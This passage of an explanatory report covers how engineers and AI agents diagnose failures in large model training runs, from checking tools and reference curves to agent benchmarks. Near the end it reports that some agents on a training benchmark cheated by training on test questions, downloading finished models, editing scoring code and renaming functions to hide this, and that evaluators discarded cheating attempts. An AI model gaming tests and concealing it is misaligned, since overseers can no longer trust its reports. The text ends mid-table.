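To learn the rules, TrainCheck records function calls and weights in small, healthy runs and tests five general patterns on these records. One pattern is that two sets of weights should be equal. On two tensor-parallel ranks, this holds for the normalization layers but not for the split matrices. TrainCheck then searches the records for a property that separates the cases where the pattern holds from those where it doesn't, and discards the pattern if it finds none. In this example, it finds a label that marks whether a weight belongs to a split matrix, so the rule becomes that weights without this label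 must be equal on all tensor-parallel ranks.

The search for a separating property matters because the pattern held in only one of every 39 cases, so a method that kept only usually true rules would have discarded it. TrainCheck learned the rule from a job on two GPUs. When the researchers reproduced BLOOM's bug, it first affected the weights in the second step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

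The full test set had 20 reproduced real bugs. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the bug taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two of the 20, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated step count that ended training early and a bug that left weights out of a saved checkpoint.

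The 90% detection rate may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the five patterns after studying 88 earlier bugs, and six of the 20 test cases came from that study. TrainCheck caught all six, and 12 of the 14 new ones. It also helped explain six open bugs in widely used training libraries.

TrainCheck's false-positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. In one investigation where the rules came from a very different kind of model, only 52 of 100 reported violations were relevant, though the researchers could dismiss most of the others quickly. Checking 100 rules usually slowed realistic jobs by less than 2%. The experiments used servers with at most eight GPUs, so they don't show how many false alarms a job on thousands of GPUs would produce.

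TrainCheck doesn't work with code that PyTorch has compiled for speed, and it can't check inside low-level programs such as flash attention. It also stores only a hash of each array of numbers, so it can't detect numbers that are too large or badly rounded, and it would miss a wrong sum that every rank shares, as in the GPT-4 story. Marin's shuffle would probably have passed too, since it used every document once, as intended.

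SmolLM3's bug is a more promising case for TrainCheck, because TrainCheck caught a bug in which several data-loading processes shared a seed. But its healthy examples would need to come from code without the same bug, because if it had learned its rules from Hugging Face's faulty code, it would have treated identical seeds as normal.

Another tool, *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), compares a distributed job with a simpler version on one GPU. It runs both for one step on the same input and compares the results layer by layer. To estimate how much difference rounding can cause, it first runs the simple version twice, the second time with tiny changes to the input. A much larger difference between the distributed and simple versions suggests a bug.

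One bug took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to move the loss 3% away from its correct value. TTrace found 11 known bugs and three new ones in the Megatron-LM library. Because it gives the two versions it compares the same starting weights, it would probably have missed SmolLM3's bug, which was in the starting weights.

### Reference runs, forecasts and evaluations

A smaller run can show what the loss curve of a larger one should look like. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, divide every value of the loss by the final loss and plot the result against the fraction of training completed. For models of different sizes, the curves nearly coincide if three things match: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per weight, and the optimizer's timescale

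τ = B / (ηλD),

where B is the batch size in tokens, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and D is the total number of training tokens. A τ of 0.1 means that the weights roughly average the updates from the last tenth of the run.

Suppose a small model's loss at 60% of training is 2.75 and its final loss is 2.50, a ratio of 1.10. If the large model should finish at 2.20, its loss at the same point should be about 2.42. A loss of 2.46 would be a warning, even if it was lower than the previous day's loss.

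This method found a bug at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, in a model with 1.8 billion weights. The raw loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but comparison with a model with 500 million weights showed that the curve began to go wrong at about 60%, roughly 126 billion tokens earlier. The engineers saw that the trouble began when the job restarted on a different set of machines, so they did not need to search for repeated text near the end of the run. They then tried different batch sizes and traced the problem to a numerical fault in the loss code that appeared only when each device processed certain amounts of text at once. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the 60% point, the new curve followed the reference closely.

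A run can depart from the reference without having a bug. In some of the larger models, the training loss fell further than expected late in the run, while the loss on held-out text followed the expected curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also shows that slightly unsuitable settings can visibly separate the curves, even when those settings barely affect the final result.

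The method can also miss a fault that is present from the start. The final loss is unknown during the run, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that best fits the curve to the reference between 25% and 50% of training. If a bug raises the loss by 2% throughout, the estimated final loss will also be 2% too high, so the curve will still match the reference.

Teams can catch a constant error like this by predicting the loss before training. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in a series of different sizes, reports such a prediction for a model with 25 billion weights. The prediction used 300 times less computation than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a later model with 129 billion weights, and that the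 run finished with a lower loss.

At a loss of 2.252, a 0.2% error is only 0.0045, while a 3% gap like the one in the TTrace example would be 0.068 and easy to notice. Two successful forecasts are too few to show how large an error should worry a team, and a forecast of the final loss can't be checked until the run ends. The small runs used for the forecast could also share a bug with the large one. SmolLM3's trial runs did, so a forecast based on them might have been wrong in the same way. At least one reference run should avoid the more complicated code, for example by training a model small enough for a single GPU.

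Evaluations during training can catch faults that a loss forecast misses, as they did for SmolLM3. Hugging Face recommends starting them early and asking other teams for checkpoints from the middle of their runs. Early scores can be uninformative because a model's score on a multiple-choice test may stay near chance while the probability it gives to the right answers slowly rises. Marin found that scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, so it also tracks those probabilities.

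Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model of SmolLM3's size passes 10²¹ operations after 56 billion tokens, or about three hours of SmolLM3's run. Even then, the scores would have helped only if the team had a sound model to compare them with. Somebody also has to look at the results or set an alarm. Jiang and colleagues, the TrainCheck researchers, mention that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stopped improving for seven days before its developers noticed.

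## What the engineers had to know

Marin's loss spiked near step 80,000 and settled at a slightly higher level. The jump was small enough to give an outsider little reason to worry, but the team worried because, according to Marin's first account, everyone had told them that a loss that doesn't settle back is bad news. Most of the diagnoses described so far depended on knowledge like this, because the reading was already on somebody's screen but was useful only to a person who knew what it meant.

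The table lists what engineers had to know to make each of eleven diagnoses. The last two columns are partly inference, because engineers seldom explain how they learned something.

| Decisive observation | Knowledge that gave it meaning | Where it came from | Written record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B's update norm jumped before its loss did | Adam can take oversized steps when its averages are out of date | a published paper | yes |
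| BigScience's 104B trials failed within a few thousand steps | wide models need smaller starting weights | two published papers | yes |
| OPT-175B's loss-scaling factor fell towards zero | gradients were overflowing FP16 | the standard method of FP16 training | yes |
| Errors in flash attention kept the same sign | BF16 rounds certain sums in one direction | the definition of the format | yes, but not the effect on training |
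| 32 neighbouring weights jumped in Meta's job | one server held all of them | the layout of the job | yes, in the job's settings |
| A loss spike at ByteDance moved between reruns | an ordinary bug recurs at the same step | debugging experience | only afterwards |
| SmolLM3's speed drops shrank when the team planned fewer steps | the data loader's index grew with the number of steps | reading the code | in the code only |
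| GPT-4.5's job crashed at rare intervals | OpenAI's code reached a path that most users' code never does | reading the code | in the code only |
| GPUs at ByteDance slowed down | a test program had removed a clock limit | the history of the machines | not reported |
| Marin 32B's training loss shifted but its validation loss didn't | a change of data can move the training loss alone | earlier changes to the data mixture | only afterwards |
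| SmolLM3 scored below SmolLM2 | how well SmolLM2 had done at the same stage | the team's previous run | yes, in saved results |

### Knowledge of the model and the machines

Understanding how optimization behaves includes knowing which settings depend on model size. According to Bekman and Foreman's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, BigScience's 104B trials kept failing early until the engineers realised that the default starting weights were far too large. They found two formulas in earlier papers. The one they chose gave a standard deviation of 0.0048 for BLOOM, and the other, √(0.4/h), where h is the width of the model, would have given 0.0053. Both are about a quarter of the default of 0.02, so the choice between them hardly mattered. The engineers hadn't known that the standard deviation should shrink as the model gets wider.

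Understanding rounding helps an engineer spot formulas that are equal on paper but give different results on a chip. The attention code in the 104B trials multiplied queries by keys before dividing by √d. Corby Rosset proposed dividing first. If d is 256 and q·k is 80,000, the score should be 80,000/16 = 5,000. But FP16 can't hold 80,000, so the chip stores infinity, which is still infinity after dividing by 16. If the code divides q and k by 4 each before multiplying them, the product is 5,000, which FP16 can hold.

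An engineer who knows how the parallel software divides the work can connect a symptom on certain ranks with the part of the model they hold. BLOOM had a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, so its embedding layer needed 7.2 gigabytes, while an ordinary block needed 4.9, according to Hugging Face. The team made the software count the embedding at each end of the pipeline as a separate block, because otherwise the first and last stages would have used much more memory than the others. If memory runs out only at the ends of a pipeline, an engineer who knows this will check the embedding before suspecting the GPUs.

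Engineers can use the same knowledge to decide which results to distrust. OPT-175B's team wasted some early tuning runs because of a bug in its tensor-parallel code, according to a set of university course notes, *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. Any conclusion about the learning rate from those runs would have been unreliable because of the bug. SmolLM3's first launch later failed because of a bug in the same kind of code.

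Engineers had to know that a faulty chip can look healthy for a long time. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine whose wrong arithmetic pushed the gradient norm to about a million. The machine had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers passing through those models were smaller, so an engineer who trusted its record would have looked elsewhere for the fault. Salpekar and colleagues mention that evaluations of the model revealed silent data corruption at Meta. The first sign of a bad chip can therefore be a disappointing test score, and the person who sees it may not work on hardware.

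### Knowledge of the data and the run

Engineers tracing how data reaches the model need to know every step between the stored text and the batch, including shuffles and cached copies. Marin's engineers had begun to suspect their shuffle before the training loss shifted, because they knew its formula could put related documents close together. The shift strengthened that suspicion. A team that knew only that the software shuffled the data might have spent the time investigating the optimizer.

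Engineers also had to know what people had changed earlier in the run. At step 18,500, the Marin team cut its batches from 8,192 sequences of text to 7,680 because it had lost one of its four groups of chips, and 8,192 doesn't divide evenly by three. The smaller batches should have made the gradients about 3% noisier, which is probably too little to see. At step 21,010, the team restored the original batch size and also moved the run to an older type of chip. Anyone investigating an odd stretch of the curve around there would need to know about both changes.

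Software can keep such a history. Marin's system records settings, code versions and datasets, according to the Google Open Source Blog. Marin still accidentally trained for about 6,000 steps with update clipping off. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues could explain the slow GPUs only because someone linked the slowdown to a diagnostic test that had seemed finished.

Comparable runs show engineers what normal training looks like and which failures to prepare for. Marin's 8B model had diverged late in training, when its learning rate was low. A small penalty on large logits stopped the final layer's weights from growing, so the team kept the penalty on throughout the last phase of the 32B run and reports no such divergence there.

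### Choosing a test

From this knowledge, an engineer can list possible causes, but then needs a test to tell them apart. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance where expert developers failed to find such a test. After more than 3,000 steps on about a thousand GPUs, the gradient norm of a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, triggered an alarm. The developers spent five days rerunning the job, switching options on and off and swapping GPU programs, but made no progress.

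The developers sensibly changed one option at a time and compared curves of the loss and the gradient norm, but the fault barely showed in those curves. A race condition had corrupted a few rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors, on one GPU and only for rare patterns of tokens. At the first step where the faulty run departed from a correct one, their losses differed by 0.00001, on a loss above 4, which was too small a difference to see.

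OpGuard computes a fingerprint of the numbers at each operation of the model, such as an attention block, in both a suspect run and a reference run. It then reports the first operation where the fingerprints differ. The engineers found the same bug this way in about 15 minutes. Zhou and colleagues list eleven difficult cases in which manual debugging had taken a median of four days. For these cases, the engineers estimated their time with OpGuard at 5 to 30 minutes.

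A person still had to explain the mismatch. In one case, the cause was the order in which the network added numbers. In another, the software overwrote the optimizer's step counter when the job resumed. OpGuard can identify the operation where such a fault first appears, but the engineer has to know that addition order affects the result, or that Adam's calculation uses the step number.

The number of reruns needed to find a bug depends on how the engineer chooses them. Suppose 64 code changes separate a good run from a bad one, and only one of them caused the failure. Undoing them one at a time takes about 32 reruns on average. Undoing half of them, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on takes six. But if the failure appears in only half of the runs that contain the bug, each rerun has a one-in-four chance of ruling out the half that contains it, and all six results are right only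 18% of the time. Repeating each test up to five times raises this to 91%, but takes up to 30 reruns. Intermittent failures therefore remove most of the advantage of halving. It usually saves time to first make the failure repeatable or find a clearer sign of it.

A smaller rerun can mislead too. One ByteDance job failed on 1,024 machines and ran without trouble on 512. The smaller job had left out the faulty machine, but an engineer might have concluded that the bug appeared only at large scale. Running the job on the other 512 machines as well would have been a better test, because it could then have failed at the smaller scale.

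### Knowing whom to ask

Engineers often got the missing knowledge from another team. Luca Soldaini, an engineer on the OLMo project, suggested Marin's option to skip suspicious updates. BigScience got practical advice before and during the BLOOM run from the developers of DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, the two libraries behind its training code. Both groups also warned it against FP16 after their own experience with a 530-billion-weight model, but by then BigScience had spent months learning the same thing from its failed trials.

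Some teams couldn't reach the right people or systems. According to Teague's notes, the OPT project's five engineers lacked access to parts of the hardware and software they depended on. In a large company, it can be unclear which team is responsible for a failure. Liu and colleagues give the example of a timeout at Meta, which may involve the model code, the training framework, data loading and checkpoints.

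Advice can also conflict, as it did over Marin's early spikes. An engineer can ask each adviser which run their advice is based on and what they expect to happen next. A prediction like "The loss will be back at its old level in 300 steps" is more useful than "you're doomed" because she can check it.

### Rules, mechanisms and borrowed remedies

Rasmussen used a flow meter to show how one reading can serve all three of his levels of behaviour. An operator who keeps the needle at a set point relies on skill and treats the reading as a signal. If the valve is closed and the meter still shows a flow, he follows a rule and recalibrates the meter, treating the reading as a sign. If the meter shows a flow even after recalibration, he has to reason about what could be happening in the pipes, such as a leak, and the reading becomes what Rasmussen calls a symbol. Rasmussen argues that a sign can trigger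 a rule but can't help anyone predict how the system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

Marin's engineers changed how they read the gradient norm in the same way. At first, they took values well above the usual 0.2 as a sign that they should clip more tightly. The spikes continued after they did, so they had to consider what happens between computing a gradient and changing the weights, which led them to the update norm. When someone has applied the rule correctly and the reading is still wrong, that is a good cue to move up a level. With error messages, engineers need this third kind of reading almost from the start. Surfing Complexity notes that interpreting them takes much more effort than noticing a spike in a graph.

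Engineers could handle most interruptions by following rules, because replacing a machine and restarting from a checkpoint solved the problem. A rule can also prescribe a test. Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, recommends responding to a NaN or a sudden jump in the loss by going back to a checkpoint and repeating the calculation to see whether the problem returns. An engineer can run this test without understanding the mechanism, but interpreting the result requires knowing, for example, whether the software is deterministic.

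Engineers had to reason from how the system worked when a symptom appeared far from its cause. Rasmussen observed that people diagnosing a fault reason down from a system's purpose to decide what should happen, and up from its physical parts to explain what did happen. The engineers who investigated Meta's 32 damaged weights did both. To find the faulty machine, they had to know both that no sensible training step would change a weight by 10 million and which server held those weights.

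In other cases, teams recovered by trying things or borrowing a remedy, and never established the cause. PaLM's engineers skipped batches, OPT's kept lowering the learning rate, and Marin's added QK-norm because it had worked elsewhere. Marin's first account of the spike that forced this change includes the remark "I dunno why." The developers of Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, made six changes at once when the routing of tokens to its sub-networks began to collapse, according to AI Council's *Model Systems*, an announcement of a talk on that run.

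Rasmussen counts trial and error as knowledge-based behaviour, since the person is still testing a plan against a goal, but on the real system instead of in thought. This is expensive on a large training run. According to OPT's logbook, leaving its machines idle cost $2,500 an hour, so a one-day trial used about $60,000 worth of computing. In the summary of her Stanford talk, included in an announcement by Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Susan Zhang admits that experiments at this scale look "rather haphazard" because teams lack the computing time to test every choice separately.

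When a run is collapsing and there is a deadline, making six changes at once can be the right decision, but it makes it hard for another team to find out later which changes it needs. Removing one change at a time would take six more runs and could still give the wrong answer. If two of the changes each solve the problem alone, removing either one leaves the run stable, and the team may conclude that neither matters.

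### Errors of judgement

Experience also misled these engineers. Zheng and colleagues describe the instinct of ByteDance's developers to look for software bugs first. This is reasonable because hardware faults of this kind are rare, but if a test for them is quick, it should still be run early.

Suppose that replaying the job on other machines takes two hours of an engineer's time, and that searching the code for a bug that doesn't exist wastes a 40-hour week. Replaying first saves time on average if the chance of a hardware fault is above 5%. If the replay detects only half of the faulty chips, the threshold is 10%. Even then, an engineer who thinks software is almost nine times as likely to be at fault would save time on average by testing the hardware first.

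In the vision-language case, the experts were right to suspect software, but they still lost five days. Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Zhou and colleagues also tried OpGuard on ten bug reports from public training libraries and found the first faulty operation in eight. Four of these bugs had long been unsolved, and the people discussing them had settled on wrong or incomplete explanations.

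Marin's main mistake was to trust its smaller and shorter runs. In its first account, the team wrote of QK-norm, "We just thought it wasn't a necessary idea, not for us." The 8B run had, however, been a good guide to the divergence late in training. Smaller or shorter runs can show that a failure is possible, but they can't rule it out under other conditions. Zhang's team had the same problem. @Scale's summary of her OPT talk lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments as a topic, and Teague's notes say that many of the team's problems were hard to reproduce at a smaller scale.

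The OPT team also trained in FP16 even though BF16 was available, which Teague's notes describe as an oversight. The team spent part of the run monitoring a scaling factor that BF16 would have made largely unnecessary.

James Reason, a safety researcher, later sorted human errors by Rasmussen's levels, according to Surfing Complexity. Slips and lapses occur in skilled routine work, and mistakes occur when people apply rules or reason from knowledge. Marin's team accidentally switched off update clipping, which looks like a lapse. ByteDance's habit of checking software first is closer to a rule-based mistake, in which people apply a generally good rule to an exception. Marin's team probably made a knowledge-based mistake when it trusted its smaller runs, because it had considered QK-norm and reasoned to the wrong answer.

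The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An automatic check of the active settings would have caught the lapse, and an early hardware replay would expose some exceptions to ByteDance's rule. Neither would have corrected Marin's reasoning, because that would have required someone to ask what the smooth 70B trial proved.

### Written and unwritten knowledge

Hugging Face describes the know-how behind large training runs as "hidden knowledge", but some of it is now public. Bekman and Foreman call reading other teams' logbooks the best way to learn, and *ML Engineering* (Bekman, 2024) lists six sets of public records from 2021 to 2023. Still, even basic facts can stay within a small group. In 2024 the researcher François Fleuret said he had no idea how anyone trains a model on 10,000 GPUs. Soumith (2024) replied with *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?*, which sets out what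 he considered fairly common knowledge among engineers who do it.

Written knowledge can be wrong or out of date. Soumith's note attributes silent data corruption to random bit flips in memory, but Zheng and colleagues later traced most of their incidents to defective GPUs. After a random flip, an engineer can restart and carry on, whereas a defective GPU will keep damaging the run until someone removes it. Small errors also go uncorrected. Hugging Face's article on BLOOM gives 255 × 255 = 65,025 as a product too large for FP16, although the format's limit is 65,504. The smallest whole number whose square overflows is 256.

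A log of settings also leaves out the reasons for them. According to the course notes on OPT-175B, curves can't show why somebody changed a setting or stopped a run, so the logbook of decisions that the engineers also kept was valuable. If the record shows only that the learning rate fell by half at a certain step, a later engineer can't tell whether the team was responding to a divergence, testing an idea or correcting a typo. She therefore doesn't know whether it is safe to raise the rate again.

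Rules in software have the same weakness. When engineers first use OpGuard on a new model, it typically reports 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as leftover numbers in unused parts of an array. An engineer recognises each one in two or three minutes and adds a one-line rule to ignore it. The next engineer doesn't have to deal with that difference, but unless someone has left a note, she won't know why it was harmless or when it might start to matter.

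Liu and colleagues report that a few engineers at Meta become experts in distributed debugging, while the rest lose days relearning the same procedure when they are on call. Publishing the procedure should help, but it doesn't replace all of the expertise. One step is to find the condition in the code that made the ranks behave differently, which will take someone who has never read the training code much longer than an engineer who helped write it.

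These accounts reveal less about how the engineers thought. Lewis Tunstall, who leads a research team at Hugging Face, says that published training reports suffer from "rosy retrospection" and omit most of the decisions that mattered. Rasmussen had better evidence for his theory, because he had recordings of technicians and plant operators describing their reasoning as they worked. The published accounts of these training runs include no such recordings, so we can't tell whether an engineer recognised a cause immediately or worked it out, or how many ideas she abandoned first. Some successful engineers may have known no more than their colleagues and happened to try the right thing sooner. Liu and colleagues don't support their remark about experts with figures for how many people can do this work or how much faster those people are.

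OPT's logbook comes closest to recording the engineers' reasoning. A team could learn more from such a log if it wrote one line before each test, stating which result it expects and what it would conclude from a different one.

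## What AI agents do when a training run fails

Scripts already restart most interrupted jobs, and only three of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work. An AI agent, which is an AI model that reads logs and code, runs commands and acts over many steps, can do some of the work that scripts can't. Several companies and research groups have described such agents, but they rarely report how often the agents are right.

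### Four degrees of delegation

A restart script involves no AI model. It follows a fixed rule, such as replacing a machine and resuming from the last checkpoint, even when that rule doesn't fit the failure.

A monitoring agent reads logs and measurements and tells people when something looks wrong. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes engineers at the AI company Anthropic who assign one agent to each component of their source-control system, which stores versions of their code. The engineers say these agents detect "subtle and novel issues" that ordinary alerts miss. The passage doesn't include the number of issues found or false alarms raised, and it isn't about training runs.

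A diagnosing agent also looks for the cause and proposes a response, but a person decides what to do. Meta's agent for collective timeouts and the agents that Nvidia (2026) runs on its own clusters both work this way. Nvidia's agents compare evidence from the hardware, the network and the job scheduler, which engineers would otherwise collect from several dashboards. These agents have read-only access, and engineers review the evidence before acting.

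An acting agent changes the job itself, for example by removing a machine, editing code or lowering the learning rate. The public examples are Microsoft's SIGMA system, a research tool called Interactive Training, and an agent that tends Marin's jobs. Marin's agent acts only on simple failures. It can correct a misspelt variable name and restart the job, but it has to report an unclear failure to a person.

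### Meta's debugging agent

At Meta, finding the cause of a collective timeout typically takes hours or days, and sometimes weeks. Liu and colleagues give their agent the records of collectives from every rank, the logs, the function calls in progress and the source code. The agent compares the ranks to find where they first diverged, then searches the source files that the function calls point to for a condition that could be true on some ranks and false on others.

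In one example, a job hangs during the backward pass because one rank has left the training step early. The agent reads the function that runs each step and finds a condition for stopping early that only some ranks would meet. This could happen if only one rank computes the score that triggers the stop, or if a rank hits an error and handles it without signaling the others. The agent reports the condition and suggests a few checks to confirm it. A person then confirms the cause and writes the fix.

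PyTorch's comparison tool, which doesn't use AI, can show which ranks differ. The agent adds an explanation of why they differ. It can also follow a code branch that someone wrote last week without needing a new rule, so it may help with new failures as well as routine ones.

The example is generic, though, and it skips the hardest step, which is determining whether a rank has stalled or taken a different path through the code. The evidence fits both, and Liu and colleagues simply assume the second. They also say that the agent needs "a little directional support" but don't explain how much. They don't report a success rate, the number of incidents or any measurement of the time saved.

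Studies of other systems suggest checking an agent's reasoning, as well as its conclusion, before trusting such a diagnosis. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose failures in web applications built from many small services. Agents often named the right service without correctly reconstructing how the fault had spread. When they failed, they had often turned to investigating unaffected services or ignored decisive evidence they had already retrieved. A prototype that guards against these errors raised the share of correctly located faults by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

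An agent could make the same kind of mistake on a training run. It might, for example, identify the right rank but blame the machine for a bug in the code. According to the summary of *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk by Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie, AI is superhuman at reading logs but still confuses correlation with causation.

### SIGMA's search for unknown faults

Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) has the best public evidence on agents and new hardware failures. The team trained models on a cluster of up to 2,144 AI chips of a new type. Many failures had no documented pattern or useful error code, so rules written for older chips often missed them.

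The system first checks its rules for known faults. If none applies, three agents work in a loop. One proposes an explanation, such as a network problem. Another writes code that compares each machine's measurements with those of the other machines and with its own past. The third decides whether the evidence is good enough or the search should continue. If one machine repeatedly stands out, the system isolates it, restarts the job on other machines and checks whether performance recovers. Another agent later writes a detection rule for the new fault and tests it on old data, so that the system can recognize the fault by rule if it happens again.

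Recovery improved quickly in 2025:

| Month | Hardware failures recovered automatically | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| March | 43% | 2.5 hours |
| April | 88% | 22 minutes |
| May | 92% | 45 minutes |
| June | 96% | 7 minutes |
| July | 98% | 10 minutes |

Most of the improvement came in April, when the team began using fixed rules to detect failures. The figures don't separate the failures that rules handled from those that the agents diagnosed. The counts may be small, since the exact July figure, 97.83%, is consistent with 45 recoveries out of 46.

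Performance can recover even if the agents isolated the wrong machine, because a restart alone sometimes fixes the problem, as it did at ByteDance. Testing the isolated machine separately would better confirm the diagnosis.

The method also depends on one machine behaving differently from the rest, so it can't find a bug that affects every machine equally. The SIGMA team describes three such failures, which took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. One was a numerical bug in flash attention, and the other two came from unsuitable settings, including the starting weights. The team doesn't credit its agents with any of these diagnoses. The team later caught a developing collapse at step 6,000 by comparing the size of the weights across layers, long before the loss would have failed at around step 30,000. The researchers had devised this check themselves by comparing failed and successful models.

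Language models helped the team explain a slowdown by pointing to two causes the engineers hadn't known about. The operating system was clearing files cached by earlier jobs at unpredictable times. Python was also freeing unused memory at different times on different ranks, so the ranks kept waiting for one another. Fixing both problems raised average throughput from 85% to 98% of its peak.

These causes were new to the team, but the training library already had an option for controlling when Python frees memory, so other engineers had evidently met that problem before. Agents can probably help most today with problems like this, which are new to a team but known elsewhere. Many of the diagnoses in earlier sections depended on a published fact, and an agent may know such a fact when nobody on the team does.

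### Interactive Training and Marin's job tender

*Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes software that lets a person or an AI agent change a training run without stopping it. Between steps, the software can change the learning rate or gradient-clipping limit, load an earlier checkpoint, or reset damaged weights. It records every command so that someone can repeat the run later.

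To test an agent, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.005, 500 times the starting rate in their normal run. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini model read a summary of recent losses and learning rates and chose whether to halve the rate, double it or leave it alone. The agent lowered the rate, and training recovered. Nine halvings would bring 0.005 down to about 0.00001, the normal starting rate.

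The experiment shows that even a 2025 model could respond sensibly to a bad loss curve. But the researchers had planted the fault, and the learning rate was the only setting the agent could change, so it didn't have to find the cause. They compared the agent's run with one left at the bad rate, but a simple rule that halves the rate whenever the loss rises might have worked as well. In a real run, the cause might be a faulty chip, and an agent that could only change the learning rate would lower it and leave the chip in place.

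Marin's agent has a broader job but strict limits. Its instructions, *Skill: Babysit Job*, tell it to check a job two minutes after launch and then every nine and a half minutes, often for four or five hours. If a small bug such as a missing import stops the job, the agent fixes it and resubmits. It must report memory exhaustion, distributed training failures, data-loading problems and unclear errors to the user. It may not restart the cluster without consent. If an error returns after one attempted fix, the agent must report it instead of retrying blindly. That rule might have stopped Lablup's 30 failed retries much sooner. A related Marin file, copied on the registry SkillsMP, requires the agent to ask before launching even an unchanged test run, unless the requester has waived this requirement.

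Marin's agent must hand over most of the kinds of failure described in earlier sections. Its instructions also require it to search the logs for the loss but don't define how large a rise is a problem. An agent that followed them literally could see the damaging loss spike near step 80,000 of Marin's run and report normal progress. These limits show what Marin was willing to delegate, and a current agent might be able to diagnose some of the failures it has to hand over.

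### Agents that train models by themselves

*PostTrainBench* (2026) measures whether an agent can do a complete, small training project. The agent gets a base model and a target test, such as maths problems or programming tasks. It has ten hours on one H100 GPU to find data, write the training code and produce a better model. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The overall score is a weighted average of the trained models' test scores, so a score of 39% doesn't mean the agent succeeded at 39% of the projects.

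Scores have risen quickly. The table combines results from Clark's newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, and from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a new agent system.

| Who trained the models | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the November 2026 comparison | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, using the GLM-5.2 model | 39.0% |
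| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

TrainExplorer has closed about 72% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. Opus 4.6 had closed 36%. Agents already do better than the developers on one test of how well a model calls software functions. OpenAI has released a stronger model since GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best agents may now score higher than this table shows.

TrainExplorer found that ordinary agents tended to keep refining their first idea. They also often changed the data and the training settings in the same experiment, so they couldn't tell which change had made the difference. Human teams also made several changes at once when trying to rescue a failing run. TrainExplorer forces its agents to change one component at a time. This raised the score on one base model from 34.2% to 37.8%, which suggests that agents also benefit from a discipline good engineers try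 to follow.

PostTrainBench leaves out most of what makes large runs hard to diagnose. It uses one GPU, so there are no other ranks to wait for and no collectives to hang. The agent can abandon a bad experiment and start another, whereas an engineer on a large run has to decide whether to throw away days of computation on thousands of chips. The score depends only on the final model, so an agent can do well without explaining a failure.

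Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or changing the scoring code. According to Clark, some renamed functions to hide what they had done. Engineers who judge an agent by a job's uptime or training loss should therefore check those numbers independently.

Larger tests exist but are still far smaller than a frontier run. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which agents tried to improve the optimizer for a small language model. Each agent had eight GPUs for up to eight days. Meta trained Llama 3 on 2,048 times as many GPUs.

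The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug and optimise training systems. It also reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely specified prompt. (Post-training turns a base model into a useful assistant.) These reports are better evidence of practical use than a benchmark, but The Decoder doesn't explain what went wrong during Luna's training or who fixed it.

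METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not believe Sol would make it possible to fully automate AI research, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR estimated that Sol could handle tasks that take a human 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR had to discard attempts in which the model cheated, which left too little data on long tasks. The range is too wide to predict whether an agent could finish a diagnosis that takes an engineer four days.

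OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that watch this newer model's internal work for misaligned behaviour and page people who can stop the model. But the monitors don't test whether its explanation of a loss spike is correct.

### Benchmarks of diagnosis

The strongest results on diagnosis come from ordinary software services. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that their company's agent passed every test on SREGym, a benchmark of faults in live systems that requires the agent to identify the cause and repair the system in the same attempt. They recall that agents used to announce an answer too early, search too narrowly and attempt large code changes when undoing a recent change would have been enough. Agents have clearly improved a lot at this work in about a year.

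These results may not transfer fully to training runs. SREGym builds each test from a real incident, so somebody already knew the cause and how to recognise a correct repair. Results can also change with the type of system. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and Yous (2026) injected faults into a service that runs language models for users and found that diagnostic methods from web services did not carry over. Most of those methods predate today's agents, so this is a reason to test agents on training runs rather than evidence that they would fail.

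*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) is closer in difficulty to a new training failure. It contains 120 real incidents from 11 distributed systems, such as storage and data-processing software. In 63% of the incidents, the report has no usable trace of the system's own function calls, and in 68% it doesn't mention the faulty function. The agent has to find the faulty code itself, as an engineer does when a training job hangs without an error. But a benchmark like this wouldn't test whether an agent can diagnose a bad learning rate or a chip that returns wrong numbers.

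### Known failures and new ones

A failure can be new to one team, or to everyone. The evidence on agents is much better for failures that somebody already understands.

| Type of failure | Example | Result |
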